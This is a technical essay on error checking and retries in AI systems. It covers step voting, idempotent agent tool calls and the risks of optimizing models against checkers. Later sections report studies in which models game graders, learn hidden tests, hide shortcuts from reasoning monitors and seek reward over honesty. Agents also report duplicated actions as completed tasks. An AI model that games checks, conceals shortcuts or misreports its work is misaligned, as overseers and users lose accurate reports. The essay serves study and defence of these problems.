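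Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, and one error ruins the result. All 1,000 steps succeed with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. A system that checks only the finished result therefore needs about 23,000 tries of the whole task on average, or about 23 million steps. If it checks every step and repeats only those that fail, each step takes 1/0.99 attempts on average, and the whole task takes about 1,010 step attempts.

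Between these extremes, a system can check after every m steps and repeat the last m if the check fails. A block of m steps succeeds with probability p^m, where p is now the success rate of one step, so a task of n steps takes n/p^m step attempts on average:

| Steps between checks | Chance that a block is correct | Average step attempts | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1,010 | 1,010 |
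| 10 | 90% | 1,106 | 111 |
| 100 | 37% | 2,732 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 23 million | 23,000 |

The best interval between checks depends on how much work a check takes. If a check takes as much work as ten steps, checking about every 27 steps minimizes the total work.

Saltzer and colleagues described the same effect for files. In their example, a network loses one message in a hundred, matching the 1% error rate here. If the application checks only the complete file and resends all of it after a failure, the expected transfer time grows exponentially with the file's length. Earlier checks avoid this growth and don't have to be perfect, since correctness still depends on the final check.

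### When the step check misses errors

The figure of 1,010 assumes a step check that catches every error. If the check misses 10% of errors but accepts every correct step, then 0.99/(0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1), or 99.9%, of accepted steps are correct. The chance that all 1,000 steps are correct is then only about 36%, because the first attempts contain ten errors on average and the check misses about one of them.

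A reliable check of the final result catches errors that the step checks miss, so the system can rerun the chain until the result is correct. This takes 2.7 runs on average, or about 2,800 step attempts, compared with 23 million with only the final check. Without a final check, the step checks could miss no more than one error in 1,000 for the chain to finish correctly 99% of the time. For a chain of a million steps, they could miss no more than about one error in a million.

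These calculations treat the steps as independent and equally hard. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, cites a study in which success on long tasks fell geometrically with the number of steps, as the formula predicts. But multiplying the success rates of individual steps can underestimate or overestimate how often the whole task succeeds. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) examines how models work out the value-added tax on a transaction, where a wrong classification at the start can distort later decisions about the country, the rate and any exemption. The estimate is too low if errors cluster on the same difficult cases, and too high if passing work from one step to the next introduces new errors.

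### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how far repeating single steps can go. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. When leading models of the time wrote out the whole solution, they usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero with more disks.

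The system, called MAKER, works as follows:

1. It uses separate model calls for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the system passes on to the next step. No call includes the earlier history, which could confuse the model.
2. It votes on each step. It samples answers until one has k more votes than any other.
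3. It discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and draws another. It makes no attempt to repair a malformed answer.

To estimate how large k must be, Meyerson and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which all wrong answers to a step are identical. The correct answer then wins with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Each extra vote in the winner's lead multiplies the odds that the winner is correct by p/(1 − p). At p = 99%, a lead of three gives about one wrong step in 970,000, so a million-step task would fail two times out of three. A lead of four gives one wrong step in 96 million, and the task would succeed 99% of the time.

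The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At p = 99%, a 95% chance of a flawless run requires a lead of three votes for 1,000 steps, four for a million and six for a billion. The total number of calls for s steps therefore grows in proportion to s × ln s. If each call had to produce several moves, the number of calls needed would rise exponentially with the number of moves per call, because two votes agree only if their whole sequences match.

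Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured several models' error rates on random steps and projected the cost of using each. They chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, which had by far the lowest projected cost among the proprietary models they compared. A lead of three votes was enough to meet their 95% target. The system then made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most of the cost came from the first three votes on each step, since the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after that.

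The formula also assumes that a wrong first vote on a step doesn't make the second vote more likely to be wrong. In an early test that ran 10,000 random steps twice, no step failed both times. But in the full experiment, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Discarding suspicious answers reduced this number. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. These long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they contributed to the double errors.

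Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and tried to move disk 13 instead of disk 2. Two of these answers proposed the same illegal move but gave different resulting positions, so the system counted them as separate candidates. This made it easier for the correct answer to pull ahead.

### What made the puzzle favourable

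The puzzle divides into single moves, and the prompt supplied a strategy that determines each one. A short list describes the whole position, so no important information is lost between calls. Correct answers to a step are identical, so votes are easy to count. The correct moves were also known in advance, so the researchers could measure p cheaply before paying for the full run. A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, so the experiment tests how reliably a model can carry out a known procedure.

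Few large projects offer all of this. In writing a software system, for example, someone has to decide what the steps are, and a mistake in that plan can survive even if every step is carried out perfectly. Two correct versions of a function may have few lines in common, so counting votes requires judging whether they are equivalent, and that judgment can also be wrong. Meyerson and colleagues began to address such tasks with a version in which the model also divides the problem, and the division is chosen by vote. It multiplied five-digit numbers without error and six-digit numbers with 95% accuracy.

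Even when models know the strategy, some steps may be too hard for voting to make reliable. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the strategy for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces change places by sliding and jumping. Each call handled one step, and an answer won once it led by three votes. The puzzle takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is only 168 for n = 12. OpenAI's o4-mini completed it in 76% of runs with 11 pieces a side, but in only 16% with 12.

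Checkers Jumping differs from the Towers of Hanoi in how the errors are distributed across steps. In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps but failed more than half the time on a few. More votes can't help on a step where the most common answer is wrong, and one such step is enough to make the whole task fail.

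Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is to give the model more context at these points. If the first votes on a step disagree, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the system votes on the plans' answers for that step. A bad move often leads to a visible contradiction a few moves later, so the model can correct it. This raised the success rate to 100% with 11 pieces and 56% with 12. The hard steps also differed considerably between models, which suggests that switching models at a disputed step would help. A reliable test of each step would also help, because the correct answer would not have to win a vote.

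### Checking claims while the model reasons

Steps can also be checked within a single answer. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) do this for mathematics and compare their method with checksums and retransmission. While the model writes a solution, a conventional program picks out each completed equation and calculates both sides, using sample values for any variables. The check takes about 25 milliseconds and runs alongside the model. If the two sides differ, the program deletes everything the model has written after the faulty line, adds a note giving the two values, and lets the model continue. It intervenes at most three times per problem.

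The researchers tested three open models on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five runs per problem:

| Model | Correct without checks | Correct with checks | Additional tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 7% |

The checks add so few tokens that extra computation can't explain much of the gain, unlike with the error messages in Verma's experiment. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points on answers in which the program found a false equation, and stayed the same on the others. For the largest model, about 82% of the gain came from problems that it solved in some runs and not in others, as we would expect if the checks mainly catch transient slips.

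Unlike retransmission, the method leaves the faulty line in the text, and the model has to work out the correction. The model did so in only 21% to 51% of the wrong answers that the program would have flagged. The program also tests each equation in isolation, so every equation passes if the model misreads the problem and then calculates correctly. The program found a false equation in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, so the final answer still needs its own check.

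### When a retry does something twice

Repeating a calculation takes only time and money. But many models now work as *agents*, which act on other systems through *tool calls*, requests that ordinary software carries out. An agent may charge a credit card, send an email or start installing a program. A network receiver uses sequence numbers to recognize and drop duplicate packets, but a bank that receives a second payment order may pay again.

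The trouble usually starts when an acknowledgment is lost. Suppose an agent orders a payment and gets no reply before the timer runs out. The order may never have reached the bank. The bank may have paid, but its confirmation was lost. Or the order may still be waiting and go through later. The agent receives the same timeout in each case. Repeating the order is right in the first case but causes a double payment in the other two.

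The network cannot solve this problem for the application. Saltzer and colleagues point out that when an application repeats a request on its own initiative, the network treats the repeat as a new message, so only the application can recognize the duplicate. Their example is a user who gets no response from a remote computer and logs in a second time.

One solution is to use *idempotent* operations, which have the same effect whether the system performs them once or several times. Setting a customer's status to "active" is idempotent, while adding 10 dollars to an account is not. The other solution is to attach a unique identifier, called an *idempotency key*, to the request. The service stores the keys it has processed, and if a key arrives again, it returns the original result without repeating the action. The key does the job of a sequence number, as long as the service still has it stored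 and the sender uses the same key when it retries.

### Checking before repeating

If a service accepts no keys, an agent can still check whether the action has happened before trying again. In August 2026, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana tested this in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, using software placed between the agent and its tools. After an unclear response, the software waits briefly and looks up whether the intended result exists. It reports success if the result exists, sends the request again with the same key if it doesn't, and waits and looks again if the lookup is inconclusive.

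The agent, which ran on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, had two tasks in a simulated environment. One was to create a customer record, activate it and send a single welcome message. The other was to enter an invoice and create a matching record. The simulation injected timeouts, delays before a change became visible, partly completed operations and conflicts with other changes. The probability of a timeout was 5% at the low fault level, 20% at medium and 35% at high. Mansoor and colleagues compared the software with an agent told to retry without checking first and to leave out the keys. They ran each combination of task, fault level and method 25 times, for 300 runs in total.

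| Task | Fault level | Success, plain retry | Success, check first | Runs with duplicates, plain retry | Runs with duplicates, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

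Checking first reduced duplicates in all six settings, and the reduction was statistically significant in four. Much of the difference does not appear in the success column. On the invoice task with many faults, plain retries reached the right final state 96% of the time but duplicated something in three out of four runs.

A separate test on the customer task compared three versions. Plain retries succeeded in about 58% of runs and caused duplicates in 42%. Checking and then retrying if necessary succeeded in 72% and caused duplicates in 28%. Checking without ever retrying did at least as well, with 80% and 20%. The benefit therefore came from looking up the result, and each retry was another chance for an error. The experiment has only two tasks, and its baseline is an agent instructed to be careless, so it is weak evidence of what a capable agent would do without that instruction.

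### Requests that are still under way

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested that in September with nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in 25,930 runs on simulated services. The instructions were to perform each action exactly once. When a request had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked whether it had happened before retrying. When the request was still under way, they duplicated it in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and sent it again, and then both requests went through.

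Li proves that no policy based only on looking can avoid this. The original request may be lost for good, or it may go through after a long delay. To complete the task in the first case, the agent must eventually resend the request. If the delay in the second case is long enough, the agent will have seen exactly the same things by then, so it will resend the request there too and cause a duplicate.

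Waiting helps only if the longest possible delay is known. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got the correct result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour got the correct result in only 84% of runs.

Keys worked much better. In a second version of the services, every action that was unsafe to repeat accepted a key. The following figures cover four of the models:

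| What happened | Duplicates with the original services | Duplicates with keys available everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| The action succeeded but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| The action succeeded but the service reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| The request was still under way | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

The last case produces no error, so an agent has no reason to check. Only a key sent with the first request can prevent the duplicate. The percentages apply to runs in which Li deliberately introduced the fault, so they don't show how often duplicates occur in ordinary use.

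Being able to look up an action's result can even do harm if the information is outdated. The agents duplicated actions less often when they could not look up the result (13%) than when they could (28% to 31%), because without a lookup they usually asked a human operator. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so the user had no reason to suspect a problem.

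### Why a model's retry may be a different request

A network sender resends the same bits, but a model normally writes its request anew, and the wording can change even at temperature zero. If the request's identifier also changes, the service treats the retry as a new request. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a state saved before an action it had already completed. In all ten trials, the agent repeated the action with a new identifier and the server carried it out again. In ten trials where the agent was not restored, there were no duplicates.

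In Li's experiment, agents resent a request that was still under way using its original key in 432 cases, and none of these caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one.

Misleading labels can also cause a model to choose the wrong key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models the original key and an invalid one after a timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original in only 10 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid key a "candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. Li recommends leaving the choice of key to ordinary software, which can assign one key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies.

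According to Liu and colleagues, a retry is justified if the service guarantees that a repeat with the same key has no further effect, or if reliable evidence shows that the original request has ended without effect and cannot take effect later. A lookup that finds nothing is not sufficient evidence for the second condition.

Restarting a task from the beginning repeats every payment and message that the first run completed, unless each has a key that survives the restart. Repeating only the failed step risks duplicating only that step's action.

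### Actions that permit only checking beforehand

Keys prevent an agent from doing the right thing twice, but they don't help if the action was wrong in the first place. Whether the system can then try again depends on what it can undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course during a task, sorts actions into four classes:

| Class | Example | What a retry requires |
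|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Looking up a price | Nothing |
| Has an exact inverse | Renaming a file | Reversing the change |
| Allows only compensation | Charging a customer | A refund, which has costs of its own |
| Allows neither | Sending an email that someone then reads | Nothing can restore the earlier state |

Databases have long handled the third class with a method called a saga. The system prepares a compensating action for each step and, if the task fails, runs the compensating actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026), a study of risk prevention for agents, describes several systems that apply this method to language models. Compensation does not erase the original action, and Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

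For the fourth class, all checking has to happen before the action. This class includes sending an email that someone then reads, publishing a confidential document, and transferring money to someone who will not return it. The retry loop still works on the draft. A model can write an email twenty times, and a checker can reject nineteen versions, because none of them has been sent. The system then sends the accepted version once, and the chance that it is right is the r of that loop. An end-to-end check afterwards may still find a mistake, but a retry can no longer remove it. Zhang therefore recommends letting agents explore freely and concentrating checks at the points where an action becomes irreversible.

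Designers can reduce the number of irreversible steps. *Revisable by Design* argues that better tools can make an action easier to undo, but a better model or prompt can't. For example, a mail service that holds each message for a few minutes lets the sender cancel it during that time. Designers can also move irreversible steps to the end of a task, so that the task can still restart cleanly if an earlier step fails.

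Agents do not seem to take extra care with irreversible actions on their own. After an unclear failure, agents in Li's experiment repeated an irreversible action without checking first in 9.6% of runs and a reversible one in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Software outside the model can enforce a check, but it needs information about which actions require one. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that current tool labels don't directly state how to reverse an action, who may do so, what it costs or how long it remains possible. It proposes a register of this information, which a program can apply by fixed rules without using a model, although people still have to judge whether each entry is right.

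## When the generator is optimized against the checker

Network engineers can rely on a short check value because noise on a link is independent of the check. A damaged packet passes a CRC only if its flipped bits, written as a polynomial, form a multiple of the check's fixed polynomial, which random damage rarely produces. A forger who knows the polynomial can produce a multiple every time, so α rises to 100% even though the check hasn't changed.

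A designer who expects forgers uses a message authentication code instead. The sender and receiver share a secret key, and the sender computes a short tag from the message and the key. A forger who knows the method but not the key can't compute the tag for an altered message and has to guess. With a 128-bit tag, a guess succeeds about once in 3 × 10^38 tries.

This remedy doesn't work for AI output, because there is no correct version from which to compute a tag. A developer can keep the checker secret, such as by hiding the tests, but every verdict reveals a little about what passes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a METR evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests.

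Selecting outputs by the checker's scores, or training the generator on those scores, can lead an AI system to produce errors that the checker misses, even if no person or model intends to deceive anyone.

### Taking the highest score

Many systems draw k outputs, have a judge score each one, and return the one with the highest score, rather than stopping at the first accepted output. Each score reflects both the output's quality and the judge's error, so the highest of many scores tends to include a large error in the output's favor.

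Suppose a generator is right 30% of the time, and the judge scores every correct output above every ordinary mistake. However, one output in 1,000 is a wrong answer that the judge scores above everything else. The system returns a correct output only if the k outputs include at least one correct answer and none of these overrated ones, which has probability 0.999^k − 0.699^k:

| Outputs drawn | At least one is correct | The highest-scoring one is correct |
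|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 76% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 98% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 90% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 37% |

A loop that returns the first output above a fixed threshold avoids this decline. If the threshold admits all the correct outputs and the overrated ones, r is 0.3/0.301, or 99.7%, for any number of attempts. The judge is equally flawed in both systems, but only the first system searches for the output that the judge overrates most.

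*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025) analyzes when further sampling starts to increase the error. In its mathematical model, the generator's answers to a question are numbers scattered around an average, and the judge gives higher scores to numbers closer to its own estimate of the right value. If that estimate is close enough to the truth, the expected error falls with every additional sample. If it is far off, the error falls at first and then rises.

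For example, suppose the generator's answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the true value is 1, and the judge's estimate is 3. With one sample, the average squared error is 2. With five, it is about 0.5, because the judge moves the choice towards the true value. With 100, the choice is well past the true value and the error is above 2 again. The error approaches 4 as the number of samples, k, grows. If the judge's estimate were exactly right, the error would eventually fall in proportion to 1/k².

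The model also covers random selection in which outputs with higher scores are more likely to be picked. A temperature controls how strongly the scores affect the choice, as in token sampling. At a high temperature the scores have almost no effect, and at a low one the system amplifies the judge's mistakes, so the best temperature lies in between.

Halder and Pehlevan observed both effects when Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered school mathematics problems and a small Mistral model judged the answers. Results were best at a particular number of samples and a particular temperature. A more detailed prompt improved the judge and lowered the best temperature. With a specialized judge that scored every step of the reasoning, errors fell almost steadily as samples increased. Halder and Pehlevan present these results as qualitative support for the theoretical model. That model treats attempts as independent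 and does not predict the best number of samples for a given judge in practice.

Selection can also happen outside the running system. A developer who tries fifty prompts and keeps the one whose outputs pass most often favors prompts whose wrong outputs happen to get past the checker.

### Training on the checker's verdicts

Unlike selection, training changes which outputs the generator produces. In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes several attempts at each problem, a checker scores them, and the training software makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Because the software uses only the scores, it reinforces wrong outputs that the checker accepts just as it does correct ones.

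A simple model shows how this affects α. Suppose 30% of outputs are correct at first, 69.9% are ordinary mistakes, and 0.1% contain an error that the checker always accepts. The checker accepts 90% of the correct outputs and 2% of the ordinary mistakes. Each unit of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of output by e^a, where a is that kind's acceptance rate, and then rescales the frequencies so they add to 100%.

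| Units of training | Outputs that pass | Outputs that are correct (p) | Wrong outputs that pass (α) | Accepted outputs that are correct (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 30% | 2% | 95% |
| 5 | 88% | 97% | 18% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 90% | 98% | almost 100% | 97% |
| 40 | 92% | 85% | almost 100% | 83% |
| 60 | 96% | 43% | almost 100% | 40% |
| 80 | 99% | 9% | almost 100% | 8% |

α rises early, while the generator is still improving, because training removes the mistakes that the checker rejects and leaves those it accepts. After five units of training, r is still higher than at the start, since correct outputs have become so much more common. Later, the error that always passes displaces correct answers, which the checker sometimes rejects. The share of outputs that pass never falls, so it gives no warning.

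### When training tolerates a bad checker

Real training often stops well before that point, and models never learn to exploit some checker errors. The 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed suggest that the kind of error matters more than its rate. Random errors, which don't depend on anything in the output, mostly slow learning. On average, a correct output scores β − α more than a wrong one, and in theory the speed of learning is proportional to this difference. If β = α, the model learns nothing, and if β is lower than α, it learns to produce wrong outputs.

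Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the checker's verdicts on 40% of the training questions. Training still raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the verdicts were right. The same checker would help far less in a retry loop, because each answer the loop returns depends on a single verdict, while training can average over thousands. If the checker accepted 60% of right answers (β) and 40% of wrong ones (α), it would raise the share of right answers (r) from 50% to only 60%.

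This tolerance varies between models and training methods. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed verdicts, although the formula predicts only slower learning. In another experiment, reversing every verdict on up to 15% of the problems did little damage, but reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 percentage points.

Some non-random errors also do little harm. Incomplete tests for short programming tasks raised the training score by about 8 points without affecting accuracy on new tasks. The errors they let through did not become more common over 800 training steps. Presumably each test suite missed something different, so the model could not learn a single habit that would work on all of them.

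### When the model finds the gap

Training does much more damage if the model can learn to produce whatever triggers a false acceptance. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Egashira and colleagues planted such flaws in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer containing a certain word, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with the correct checker. With a different trigger, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the flaw worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it, because correct answers earned more reward.

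The damage depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much extra reward it received for doing so. Measuring α before training can miss both. An error that occurs in one output in 10,000 hardly affects the average, but a long training run contains many such outputs, and each one the checker accepts makes the next more likely.

Checkers that are conventional programs can have such gaps too. In a set of logic puzzles, models had to find a rule that sorts examples into classes, but the checker tested only whether each example was put in the right class. Models trained with this checker learned to list each example's class instead of finding a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. The training score and the true score diverged after about 250 steps. A stricter check that rejected such lists removed nearly all of the difference between the two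 scores.

Language-model judges are also vulnerable, and can accept even worthless outputs. In one experiment on mathematics, five of ten training runs against a judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Training can also increase less extreme errors. When a weak judge scored medical answers against written criteria, the share of criteria it newly credited as met that the answers did not actually meet rose from 39% to 65%, a trend that did not appear with a strong judge.

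These results come from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi add that nobody has directly measured how much a fixed test set understates the errors a model can exploit during reinforcement learning.

### The penalty that reached the reasoning

Some checkers read the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, since a model that takes a forbidden shortcut often mentions it there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached this reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

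| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | 26% more common |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | 61% less common |
| Share of shortcuts that the model did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who monitored only the wording would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, the number taken silently roughly quadrupled, while the number mentioned openly fell by only about a tenth.

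In a similar run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that penalizing the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, though the evidence comes from small runs that Google analyzed after the fact. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

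The penalty could make the monitor miss more shortcuts just by making admissions rarer, even if the monitor still recognized admitted shortcuts as well as before. A developer who tested the monitor on reasoning saved before the run would therefore have overestimated how many shortcuts it could still catch.

### Following the grader

Training may also teach a model to work out what the grader rewards and then do it, which is a more general habit than any single shortcut. Højmark and colleagues call this *reward-seeking*. Meinke (2026) explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that it is different from cheating. A model that solves a task honestly only because it expects a grader to catch any cheating is also reward-seeking.

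As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, both kinds of model behave the same way. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders:

1. They wrote thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader preferred one behavior and another authority preferred the opposite. The other authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or European law.
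2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks. The more the copies' behavior differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model was.

The researchers first tested the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority each time.

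They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish the job only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions also tended to follow the grader more, though the trend varied between sets.

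Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The findings apply to coding tasks and to models with implanted false beliefs, and the two sets of documents may have differed in ways the researchers did not notice. Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it.

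Reward-seeking makes α harder to measure in a retry loop. A reward-seeking model's errors depend on which check it expects, so a measurement made while it expects one grader may not hold when it expects another grader or none.

### Why varied training may spread the habit

When a model learns a narrow trick, developers usually train it on more kinds of task so that the trick no longer earns reward. This may favor reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

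Suppose a training run has 10,000 rounds, split evenly among the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced in 1,000 rounds if there are ten kinds, but in only ten rounds if there are a thousand. Working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 10,000 rounds either way. With enough variety, this habit can become more common than the task-specific tricks, even if the model rarely reasons this way at first.

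*Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis with a simplified model, reached the same conclusion. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be for it to dominate, following a power law. The argument doesn't show that reward-seeking must dominate, because learning the intended behavior can also increase reward across all tasks. But it suggests that adding more tasks with similar graders won't reliably remove reward-seeking.

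### Keeping a checker useful after training

The most direct precaution is to keep the checker used in the finished system out of training, so the generator cannot learn that checker's particular mistakes. But developers may then have to train with a worse checker and save the better one for later.

Separation also gives less protection if the two checkers miss the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models trained against one judge learned to produce outputs that also fooled a second judge, reserved for measuring true quality. Separation also weakens if a developer repeatedly chooses between versions of a model by their scores on the reserved checker. A company that buys access to a model often can't find out which public test suites or judges the developer used in training.

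Developers therefore also need to measure α again after every training run, on wrong outputs from the new model. This gets harder as the model improves. If 97% of its outputs are correct, somebody has to grade about 33,000 outputs to collect 1,000 errors. Grading a random sample of accepted outputs takes less work and estimates r directly for the tasks in the sample. Gupta and Joshi also recommend tracking a trusted score alongside the training score, so that developers can notice the problem during the run if the gap between the two grows.

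Repairing a checker helps against known errors. In one study, researchers retrained a judge on outputs that it had wrongly accepted. This prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a new search found further outputs that the repaired judge wrongly accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. Occasional use of a trusted checker may not be enough either. In the arithmetic experiment, when one was used at every tenth training step, learning was delayed rather than stalled, but preventing a collapse required using one at every second step.

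*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids penalties. When a monitor detects cheating, the method confines what the model learns from that output to a separate set of parameters, which are deleted after training. In the paper's experiments, this could also prevent cheating that the monitor missed. Those experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

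The safest checker has no gap to exploit. However long a model trains against a proof checker, an invalid proof will still fail unless the checker's software has a bug. But the model can still exploit a badly written theorem statement. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 possible faults, including statements that were true for trivial reasons. If the model also writes the statements it has to prove, training will reward it for making them easy.
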